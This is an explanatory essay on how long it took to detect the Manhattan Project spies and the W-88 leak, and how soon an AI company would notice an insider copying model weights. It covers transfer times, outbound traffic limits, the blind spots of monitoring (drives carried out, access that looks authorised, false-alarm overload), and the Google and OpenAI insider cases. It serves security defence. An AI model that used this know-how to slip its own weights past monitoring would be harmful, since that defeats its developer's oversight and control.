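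Identifying FOGEL took about 65 years. Historians have matched the code name to Russell McNutt, an engineer with the company that designed the uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, and have proposed a name for QUANTUM. They relied on notebooks, made public in 2009, that Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, had filled with extracts from the agency's files. The FBI had questioned McNutt because he was a friend of Julius Rosenberg, but according to Pruitt it never suspected him of spying.

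Others left no trace in the decrypted cables. Vassiliev's notebooks contain a 1947 KGB message that the Venona analysts never read. It concerns a Los Alamos source code-named GODSEND, who was almost certainly Seborer. The analysts learned even less about the GRU. Haynes told Smithsonian magazine that historians knew "next to nothing" about the extent of the GRU's operation against the Manhattan Project until Koval's case emerged.

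An invented example shows how much the missing spies matter. Suppose that ten spies steal secrets in the same year and that historians look back 40 years later. Investigators found seven, after 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 14 years. These lags add up to 42 years, an average of 6. The other three are still hidden, so each has a lag of at least 40 years. The total for all ten is therefore at least 42 + 120 = 162 years, an average of at least 16.2.

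| | Seven spies found | All ten spies |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag | 6 years | at least 16.2 years |
| Middle lag (median) | 5 years | 8 years |
| Share found within five years | 57% | 40% |

The true average is at least 2.7 times the apparent one, and it grows with every year that the three stay hidden. The median stays at 8 years however long they remain hidden, because it depends only on the fifth and sixth spies in order of discovery. But the historians can calculate it only if they know that there were ten spies. If they know of only seven, they will report a median of 5 years and see no sign of a mistake. If half or more of the spies are still hidden, even the median has no upper limit.

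The real record has already shifted in this way. In 1990 the public knew of only three of the seven spies in the first table (Nunn May, Fuchs and Greenglass), whose official lags average about three years. Adding the four exposed since then raises the average to between seven and eight years. Including McNutt would raise it to about 15, if his lag ended when historians named him.

The remaining bias may be smaller than it looks, because a productive spy appears in more cables and meets more couriers, and so is more likely to be found. Those still hidden may have passed on less. Fuchs fits this pattern, but Hall and Koval do not. Hall gave away important details of the plutonium bomb and kept his secret from the public for half a century. Koval may have supplied a working part of the first Soviet bomb, and without the award few people outside Russian intelligence would know his name.

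## How soon would an AI company notice that an insider had copied its weights?

None of the investigations into the seven atomic spies began because a laboratory noticed a loss. An AI company has a better chance of noticing, because nobody can memorize a model the way a physicist could memorize a bomb design. A model with one trillion parameters is a list of one trillion numbers, which would take nearly 32,000 years to read at one per second. The thief has to use a computer to read the file and write a copy, then get the copy out of the company's control, and the company can record each of those steps.

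A company can log a theft without noticing it. In the best-documented insider case in the AI industry, Google had logs covering the theft from its first day but did not find most of it until 19 months later.

### What a copy leaves behind

Access records list which account opened which file, when, and from which device. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took files about the company's AI supercomputers, describes how Google kept such records. Google required every device to identify itself before joining the network, and restricted the most sensitive files to employees who needed them for their work. A company with records like these can produce a short list of the people who read a file in a given week, whereas Los Alamos could not determine even which files Oscar Seborer had been allowed to read.

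Equipment at the edge of the company's network can monitor outgoing traffic, counting the bytes in each connection and recording where they go. Google also ran data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs certain transfers, including those to personal storage accounts.

A company's computers can also record when somebody attaches a storage device and copies files to it. *Ex-Google Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Google's security systems detected an intern, Soroor Ghandali, allegedly downloading internal files to a personal USB drive.

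Cameras and door badges help connect an account or a device with a person. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had recorded the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan near an executive conference room on several dates before staff found a recorder there. At the time, the footage showed only an employee walking through his own office. The room itself had no camera until early October. The new camera then recorded him allegedly checking behind the television where the device had been, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*.

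### How long the transfer takes

If a model has *P* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, sending it over a connection that carries *R* bits a second takes 8*Pb*/*R* seconds, because a byte contains eight bits. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that takes 80,000 seconds (about 22 hours) at 100 megabits a second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the file size and the transfer time.

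| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 185 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |

These are minimum times, since they assume that the transfer has the whole connection to itself and never stops. Even so, a theft over a fast connection could begin and end within one working day. A company that checks its traffic records every Monday would then find the evidence only after the theft was finished.

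### What limits on outgoing traffic buy

A company can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data may leave the computers that hold its weights. The limit works if the copying takes longer than the company needs to notice it and react. Suppose staff review outgoing traffic once a week and need one more day to cut a connection. In the worst case, the copying starts just after a review, so they need eight days. If total outgoing traffic is limited to 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model takes 9.3 days to leave, and they stop it with about a day to spare. If the limit is 100 megabits a second, the copying finishes in less than a day, about six days before the next review.

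Such a limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces of words that average roughly four bytes in English. A service that sends its users one million tokens a second sends about 4 megabytes of plain text a second. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte weight file would take nearly three days. The real traffic is larger, because each message carries formatting and addresses and some models produce images or video. But a company that knows its normal traffic can set a limit not far above it, and a copy of the weights would then either stand out or take a long time to send.

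Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave its systems in May 2025, as part of the stricter security it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It said it expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The security standard it applied also excluded insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, so Anthropic was not claiming to be secure against such insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a "deny-by-default" policy, under which its systems may connect to the internet only with explicit approval. This policy helps even on a fast connection because it restricts where data can go, but it does not by itself slow down an approved transfer.

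Companies also have to send weights to their own data centres and to the cloud providers that run their models. A limit on outgoing data that is suitable for answering customers would make those transfers impractically slow, so companies must allow exceptions and check them separately.

None of this covers physical removal. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and carrying it out of the building adds nothing to the company's outgoing traffic, so the days of delay in the table don't apply. To protect against this, the company has to control which machines can write to removable storage, record every device that staff attach, and restrict access to the server rooms and film them.

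### Why the records may not raise an alarm

Engineers who test, improve or run a model have to load its weights, so an insider who steals them may already have permission to open the file. The access record of the theft can contain the same account, file and computer as a record of ordinary work. McConnell, a lawyer writing about the Ding case, argues that misuse of authorised access can continue for months without setting off the usual alarms, which are designed mainly to stop outsiders. He recommends that companies monitor how employees use their access as well as decide who gets it.

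Large transfers may be routine too. A company's staff and software might make 2,000 legitimate copies of large model files a day, for tests, backups and new servers. If its monitoring software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would get 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take five hours a day. A single real theft that year would add one alarm to those 7,300, and an analyst who had found every earlier alarm harmless could easily dismiss it. The company could make the software less sensitive, so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of copies. That would reduce the false alarms to 730 a year but make the software more likely to miss the theft.

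An unauthorized copy is easier to notice when fewer people and machines handle the weights. In an invented example, if only twenty people can open a file and the company copies it twice a week, someone can check every copy against a request, but that is impossible with 2,000 copies a day.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google noticed one of Ding's uploads within about six days and missed the others for up to 19 months. He uploaded files from China on or about 2 December 2023, and a Google investigator was questioning him by 8 December. According to the indictment, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything, but did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded to another personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

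Google found those earlier uploads on or about 29 December. The Wire China reports that its security staff received a tip that day about Ding's activities in Beijing. They searched the history of his network activity and discovered the files. That was 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last, so the lag for the main theft was between 8 and 19 months. (Counting to the alert of early December, as is often done, makes it slightly too short.)

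Google's automated tools and analysts regularly checked its activity data for signs of misuse, but they missed a year of Ding's uploads. Investigators seem to have found the uploads almost immediately once they had a reason to search his history. That reason came from outside the company, as it did in most of the nuclear cases. If Ding had not presented himself to investors as a chief executive, Google might have accepted his signed statement and closed the matter.

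The camera footage also went unexamined until the tip. Badge records placed Ding in his American office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. Investigators found that the records were false when they checked footage from the building's entrance on or about 29 December.

The three weeks between the first interview and the full search gave Ding time to act. Evidence at his trial, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and therefore after Google had questioned him. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

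McConnell treats the case as an example of early detection and prompt reporting, which is fair for the December upload but not for the main theft. Google could have made its 29 December search three weeks earlier, on 8 December, because a company that catches someone copying one sensitive file has good reason to check what else he has copied. This criticism is easy to make in hindsight, since at the time Google had only a small set of files and an employee with a plausible explanation.

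Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. On 20 August a federal judge threw out some of the convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). These were the seven for economic espionage, thrown out because it had not been proved that Ding knew his actions would benefit China's government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* His seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand. On 1 September, more than four years after the first upload, the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

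### The Ghandali case

Google's systems flagged another engineer, Samaneh Ghandali, in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. The authorities arrested her 30 months later, on 19 February 2026, along with her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked for a different technology company, and her sister Soroor, the former intern. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to steal trade secrets about processors. All three have pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV's *3 Iranian Techies Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From US Companies*.

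TechSpot reports that Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent more than 300 files to an outside communications service while she worked at Google, and that her sister allegedly sent another 34. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, gives no date for the first transfer, so the detection lag cannot be calculated from it. The announcement alleges that, after detection, Ghandali signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that she and her husband then continued for months to open Google files they had stored on their own devices.

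Ding and Ghandali each gave Google a signed assurance, and prosecutors say both were false. Closing an employee's account prevents further copying but does not affect existing copies. If the file had been a complete set of weights, the thief would have kept a working model even after prompt detection.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI staff took two days to find the recorder, but that is the lag for that device alone. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors later claimed Alfozan's computer contained dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI, made throughout September, and that he had uploaded some of them to Dropbox. If so, the earliest recordings were about five weeks old when the FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and investigators found them because the recorder had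 already led them to him.

Some of the evidence against him also came from records that OpenAI already had. According to the Los Angeles Times, the complaint cites questions he asked an internal software tool about which rooms the company's leaders used. An employee might ask that for many innocent reasons, and the question became suspicious only after somebody found a recorder in one of those rooms.

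Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The charge against him concerns intercepting conversations, not espionage, and he has pleaded not guilty. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, one of them said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have confidential material for his work without having stolen it. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

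The lags in these cases vary more by what was taken than by company:

| Item copied or recorded | Lag | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's main uploads | 8 to 19 months | Outside tip, then a search of the logs |
| Ding's December upload | at most 6 days | Google's monitoring |
| Samaneh Ghandali's files (alleged) | unknown | Google's monitoring |
| Recorder at OpenAI (alleged) | about 2 days | Staff found the device |
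| September recordings at OpenAI (alleged) | about 1 to 5 weeks or more | Inquiry into the recorder |

None of these cases is a proven theft of weights. Ding took mostly documents, and a thousand documents can be less than a thousandth the size of a large weight file. His uploads would have added little to Google's normal traffic, so they would have been easier to overlook than a terabyte of weights. The 19-month lag may therefore be too long an estimate for weights sent over a network. It is more relevant to weights carried out on a drive, which monitoring of network traffic would not detect, whatever their size.

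### Wide access inside the company

Monitoring is harder when many employees can open sensitive material. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own. Staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recorder.

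OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. The report is therefore not evidence that most OpenAI engineers could copy a model. The report's sources are anonymous and the company has an interest in disputing them, but the two accounts largely agree about the shared code and differ over how much it reveals. The code would still help a thief, because weights are easier to run with the software written for them.

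Three of the people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often altered these tools, and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. According to one of the sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

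An outsider can also use an insider's access. Hacktron AI, a security company, said that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. Access records for such an intrusion contain the employees' names, so the activity looks authorised. That may delay detection and can lead investigators to suspect the wrong person.

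### How long intrusions usually go unnoticed

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and the victim's discovery of it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median dwell time was 11 days in the intrusions it investigated during 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim's own staff discovered the intrusion, 26 days when an outside party told them, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand. In 57 per cent of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation.

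These figures are a poor guide to how soon a company would notice stolen weights. They cover only intrusions that organisations discovered and had Mandiant investigate, so they leave out those nobody has found, just as the list of known spies leaves out those still hidden. Criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves, whereas someone stealing a model for a government or a competitor gains by staying quiet. Most of the intruders were outsiders who had to break in, which can raise an alarm that an employee's normal login would not.

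The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, reported in 2025 that organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. Its survey covered careless employees, who caused more than half of the incidents, as well as thieves. Containing an incident also differs from noticing it. Google, for example, noticed Ding's December upload within six days but contained very little until 29 December.

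### A range of plausible lags

The detection lag for stolen weights depends mainly on how the theft comes to light, so no single number can describe it. The ranges below are judgements based on the cases above, not measured frequencies.

| How the company finds out | Plausible lag | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm goes off and somebody checks it promptly | hours to a week | Ding's December upload |
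| A later review or another inquiry uncovers the copying | weeks to several months | September recordings at OpenAI |
| Someone outside gives a tip | months to about two years | Ding's main uploads |
| None of these happens | years, or never | Atomic spies still unidentified |

A company that strictly limits outgoing traffic, lets few people near the weights and checks every large transfer could reasonably hope to detect a theft over its network within a week. It could take months to notice that someone had removed a drive, if its device records and cameras didn't capture the removal or nobody checked them. If a patient insider is working for a foreign intelligence service, the lag could well exceed a year and outlast the model's useful life, because the service has no reason to reveal that it has the weights.

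## Did the use of stolen nuclear secrets reveal the thefts?

A government may reveal that it has stolen a secret by using it. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union used information from Klaus Fuchs when it exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An American aircraft picked up debris from the explosion five days later, but this did not lead anyone to Fuchs. In the 1990s, Chinese nuclear tests did make American officials suspect a theft. The officials never established who was responsible, and their search for a spy accidentally uncovered a different security breach.

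### How the United States detected the Soviet test

In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. By the spring of 1949 its weather planes routinely carried filter papers that trapped dust from the air over the North Pacific. The crews, who didn't know what the papers were for, changed them every three hours, and technicians on the ground measured the papers' radioactivity.

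On 3 September 1949 one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska, and one of its filter papers gave 85 counts a minute, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's internal journal. The alarm threshold was 50 counts a minute, lowered from 100 at the start of August. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr's (2009) introduction to a collection of declassified documents on the test.

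By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. British planes joined after the US government warned London that the cloud would pass north of Scotland. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the cloud. The US Navy also found debris in rainwater that it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington.

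While scientists were still studying the samples, the armed forces' research board ordered a stop to further spending on long-range detection, and the programme's managers had to persuade its chairman to reverse the order. According to *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996), the test might have stayed secret without the detection system. The Soviet government said nothing about the test until President Truman announced it on 23 September.

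### What the debris showed

On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford as possible sources of the radioactive dust over the Pacific.

Chemists could narrow this down because splitting uranium or plutonium leaves radioactive fragments that decay at different, known rates. For example, half of any barium-140 decays in about 13 days and half of any zirconium-95 in about 64 days, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves roughly every 16 days. If the ratio has fallen to 65 per cent of its starting value, the atoms split about ten days ago. Different pairs of fragments give the same date if they came from an explosion, which makes them all at once, but different dates if they came from a reactor, which makes them over weeks or months.

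The samples indicated an explosion in the last days of August, and meteorologists traced the winds back to Asia. The debris also contained neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. The air force's analysts concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy layer around the core that holds it together for an instant longer. They later found weak signals in old acoustic records and used them to determine the site, the time and a yield of about 20 kilotons.

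The debris revealed a lot about the bomb, but not where its design came from. An explosion vaporises the bomb, so the debris preserves its materials but little evidence of its shape. Any country that built a plutonium bomb would leave plutonium in the air. Uranium was also an obvious choice for the tamper because it is very dense and a bomb project would already have plenty of it.

### Why the early date did not expose the spies

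The date of the test was more suspicious than the debris, because American intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the CIA's forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, and again on 20 September, three weeks after it.

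One senator, Edwin Johnson of Colorado, suspected that the Soviet Union had had help. On 17 October 1949 he asked the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, why Soviet scientists would "stumble on to the very best way" without assistance. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was highly proficient. Eight days later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) used the Soviet test to calculate how much plutonium the country must have produced, and inferred that at least one reactor had been running since about October 1948.

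Johnson was right about the help, but the early date was weak evidence for it, because the CIA's forecasts had relied heavily on the belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. They had also considered espionage, but judged that the lack of good ore would cancel out any benefit from it.

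Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. The test came about 46 months before the date the CIA considered most probable, so by his estimate the stolen information accounts for a quarter to a half of the surprise. Without it, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still roughly two to three years ahead of the forecast, so most of the surprise probably came from the CIA's own mistakes.

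Other advantages are hard to separate from the spying. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Soviet scientists found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, thought it had saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. The bomb was still late by Kurchatov's own schedule, since he had originally promised it for 1947.

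The test played no part in exposing Fuchs. AFSA (1950), a memorandum by the American armed forces' codebreaking agency, credits his identification to the decrypted cables.

### A copied bomb and a hidden source

The first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design closely. Yulii Khariton, its chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Some Russian accounts call the bomb an exact copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Holloway thinks it probably was not, because reproducing every detail would have cost more than making small changes.

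If the Soviet enrichment plants had worked sooner, the first bomb would have used uranium in a simpler design that fires one piece into another. The debris would have looked quite different, although Soviet intelligence would have stolen just as much. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy. Soviet physicists could evidently design a bomb themselves, and copying mainly saved time.

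Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from. He shared some of it with Khariton, but others believed that a second secret group was working on the same problems. He became known for his brilliant intuition, though some of his insights came from intelligence reports. Many of the scientists learned the real source only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

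This secrecy also protected the spies. If one of Kurchatov's physicists had defected in 1949, he might have sincerely told the CIA that his colleagues had worked everything out unaided. Decades later, Russians still argued bitterly over who deserved the credit. Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version* rejects the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb.

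A resemblance between two designs can be misleading evidence of theft, as the hydrogen bomb shows. The first Soviet version, which the physicist Andrei Sakharov called the "layer cake", resembled an American idea known as the "Alarm Clock", but Holloway considers it an original Soviet design. Fuchs had also passed on early American work on a different hydrogen bomb, and Soviet scientists pursued that approach until 1954 without getting a workable weapon. An American who judged by resemblance would have suspected that the layer cake was stolen and missed the theft of the work Fuchs passed on.

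American experts disagreed about the value of this material even after Fuchs had confessed. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe argued that it would have been of little use, because the American ideas of Fuchs's time had turned out to be wrong. Edward Teller, who had led much of that work, replied that Soviet scientists could have reached the right idea by modifying the early ones. Fuchs's own account did not help settle this, because he falsely told the FBI that he had not passed on one important idea, the use of radiation to compress the fuel.

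### Chinese tests and the W-88 warhead

In the second case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, a series of Chinese explosions in the early 1990s suggested that China was developing smaller, lighter thermonuclear warheads. This time, American officials doubted that Chinese scientists could do this alone and suspected that China had stolen American designs. Outsiders had less physical evidence than in 1949 because China was testing underground. The shock waves from an underground test indicate its yield but not the weight or shape of the device.

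In 1995 a Chinese man outside China volunteered a pile of documents to the CIA. One, an official paper marked secret, contained design information on the W-88, the warhead of the American Trident II submarine missile. Press reports dated it to 1988. If that is right, China had held the information for at least seven years before American officials learned of the loss.

The CIA came to believe that Chinese intelligence had sent the man. It is unclear why China would want to reveal a theft, but the paper contained information that was still classified, so the CIA could not dismiss it as a fabrication.

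The affair became public through a House of Representatives committee, chaired by Christopher Cox, that had been studying transfers of satellite and missile technology to China. In the public version of its report, released on 25 May 1999, the committee stated that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and on the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. The committee believed the thefts had accelerated the modernisation of China's nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. It predicted that China's next generation of warheads would use elements of the stolen designs, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999).

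Critics thought there was too little evidence for these conclusions. The committee's staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998, and its members heard testimony about it at just two hearings, according to *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, an article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms control. Another of the group's articles called the report an "extreme worst-case assessment" that rested mainly on one reference in a Chinese document.

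In April 1999 the intelligence agencies published the main findings of their own damage assessment, which was more cautious about what China had obtained. They accepted that espionage had given China at least basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W-88. But as the Arms Control Association points out, nobody knew whether China had acquired any blueprints or design documents. The agencies also listed other sources of Chinese progress, including published work, contact with foreign scientists and China's own research, and concluded that they could not determine how much each had contributed.

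In July 1999 the Chinese government announced that it had developed the neutron bomb and small warheads by itself. China had an obvious reason to say so, and the announcement did not explain how classified details of the W-88 ended up in a Chinese document. The document is good evidence that information leaked, but much weaker evidence that the warheads China tested depended on the leak.

### How much an early success proves

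American officials underestimated their rivals' scientists in 1949 but did not look for a theft. They may have underestimated them again in the 1990s, when they did look for one. A rival's early success is strong evidence of theft only if the rival was unlikely to succeed alone, and outsiders often misjudge that likelihood.

An invented example shows how much. Suppose that officials initially put the chance of a theft at 30 per cent. They think that a rival with the stolen design has a 60 per cent chance of an early success, and a rival without it a 20 per cent chance. When the early success comes, the probability of a theft rises to

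(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 56 per cent.

If the rival's scientists are better than the officials thought and would have had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding unaided, the same calculation gives a 34 per cent probability of theft, barely more than the officials' initial estimate.

Investigators can be right that something was stolen and still know little about what it was, and less about who took it. A nuclear test doesn't show whether the country that ran it had a stolen blueprint or just a useful hint, and thousands of people may have had access to either. The W-88 investigators had a document as well as the tests, and they still looked in the wrong place.

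### Why the inquiry settled on Wen Ho Lee

The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, began an inquiry into the W-88 in 1995. Los Alamos had designed the warhead's nuclear components, so investigators focused on people there who knew about the W-88 and had contact with Chinese scientists. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on computer codes for weapons design, met both conditions. He had visited Beijing in 1986 and 1988 with the laboratory's permission. In 1982 the FBI had overheard him phoning another scientist, whom it suspected of passing secrets to China.

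The FBI opened a full investigation of Lee in May 1996. But the information in the Chinese document had also gone to hundreds of addresses in the armed forces, other laboratories and contractors. A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows later concluded that the Energy Department's inquiry was deeply flawed and that the FBI had accepted its findings too readily. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said Lee's ethnicity had been a major factor in his selection as a suspect, which officials who ran the inquiry denied. The FBI widened its search in September 1999, but the government has never charged anyone with leaking the W-88 information.

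### The copied weapons codes

On 6 March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the laboratory dismissed Lee. Investigators then examined his office computer and found file transfers they had not been looking for. In 1993 and 1994 he had moved a large collection of weapons codes and data from the laboratory's secure network to an unsecured one and copied most of it to portable tapes. The codes simulated how nuclear weapons explode. He had made another tape in 1997, when the FBI was already investigating him.

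The detection lag was four to six years for most of the files and about two years for the last tape. It could have been shorter. The FBI believed it needed a warrant to search Lee's computer, and in 1997 Justice Department lawyers declined to ask a court for one. Later reviews found that Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring of his computer use, so investigators could probably have looked without a warrant.

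A grand jury indicted Lee on 10 December 1999 on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. The most serious counts alleged that he had intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and carried a possible life sentence. The grand jury did not charge him with giving the files to anyone. He spent most of the next nine months in solitary confinement.

Experts disagreed about how much damage the tapes could do. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the codes could change the global strategic balance. John Richter, a retired weapons designer, testified for the defence that nearly all the information was already public. Many of the files had a lower security marking when Lee copied them, and the laboratory classified them as secret only after the copying was discovered.

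The prosecution's case weakened further in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's behaviour. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologised for how the government had detained him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations agreed to pay Lee more than $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

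Of the nuclear cases, Lee's is the closest parallel to an insider copying model weights. He had authorized access to the codes, copied them with ordinary computer commands, and left the originals in place. Investigators discovered the copying through an inquiry into a different loss, not through any use of the codes abroad. The main difference is size. Lee's files totaled about 806 megabytes, which would take just over a minute to send at 100 megabits a second. A one-terabyte weight file is more than 1,200 times larger and should be easier to notice.

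The copies did not show why Lee had made them. He said he wanted backups in case the laboratory's computers lost his work. Prosecutors suggested at one point that he might have wanted the files to help him find a job abroad, and named several possible countries besides China. No court found, and no public evidence has shown, that he passed them to anyone. Seven of the tapes were missing when he was indicted. As part of the plea agreement, he answered questions about them under oath and said he had thrown them into a rubbish bin at Los Alamos. The FBI searched the local landfill and did not find them.

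## Would a rival's use of stolen weights reveal the theft?

Whether the theft comes to light depends on what the rival does with the weights. The developer will probably hear within days if the rival posts the files online, but may never find out if the rival runs the model on its own machines for its own staff.

| Use | What outsiders could observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | Perhaps faster progress, months later | The rival's staff, or a spy among them |
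| Covert state operations | The effects, such as a cyberattack | The victims and their investigators |
| Paid service under another name | The model's answers | Customers, including the developer if it can open an account |
| Open publication | The weights themselves | Anyone |
| Teacher for a new model | The new model, if the rival releases it | Users of the new model |

### Private research and covert operations

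A rival company could have its engineers use the stolen model to write code and plan experiments. A company that trains its own models has thousands of chips and would need only a few dozen to run the stolen one, so its chip purchases and electricity use would not look unusual. The first sign outside the company might be its next model, which would be better than expected but would not have to contain any of the stolen weights.

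In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee suggests that a stolen model is most useful for research if its developer has not yet released it. He gives the hypothetical example of an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, which would let a thief do 20 months' worth of research in four months. Few people outside the developer could recognise an unreleased model if a rival used it, because no customer has used it before.

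An intelligence service might use a stolen model to break into computers, sort intercepted messages or design weapons. The victim of a cyberattack would see the intrusion but not the model that planned it, and the attacker might have used an open-weight model or an ordinary paid account instead of a stolen model.

Investigators could sometimes narrow this down. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that measures AI progress, puts the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. An attack beyond the ability of any open-weight model would therefore suggest that the attacker used a closed one, and that model's developer could search its records for an account used in the attack. If the developer found nothing, theft would be more plausible. However, the attacker might have spread its requests over many accounts, used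 another company's model or relied on very skilled people.

A developer can normally see some misuse because its customers' requests pass through its computers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this is partly how Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts. A stolen copy of Claude would send nothing back to Anthropic, and the thief would have no account to ban.

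### A paid service under another name

If a rival sells access to the stolen model, the developer can buy a subscription and compare the answers with its own model's. The developer cannot rely on the name the model gives itself, because a thief can retrain it to give a different one. Even someone without the weights can try to disguise a model by adding instructions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory, describes how MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, inserted instructions to make Anthropic's Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

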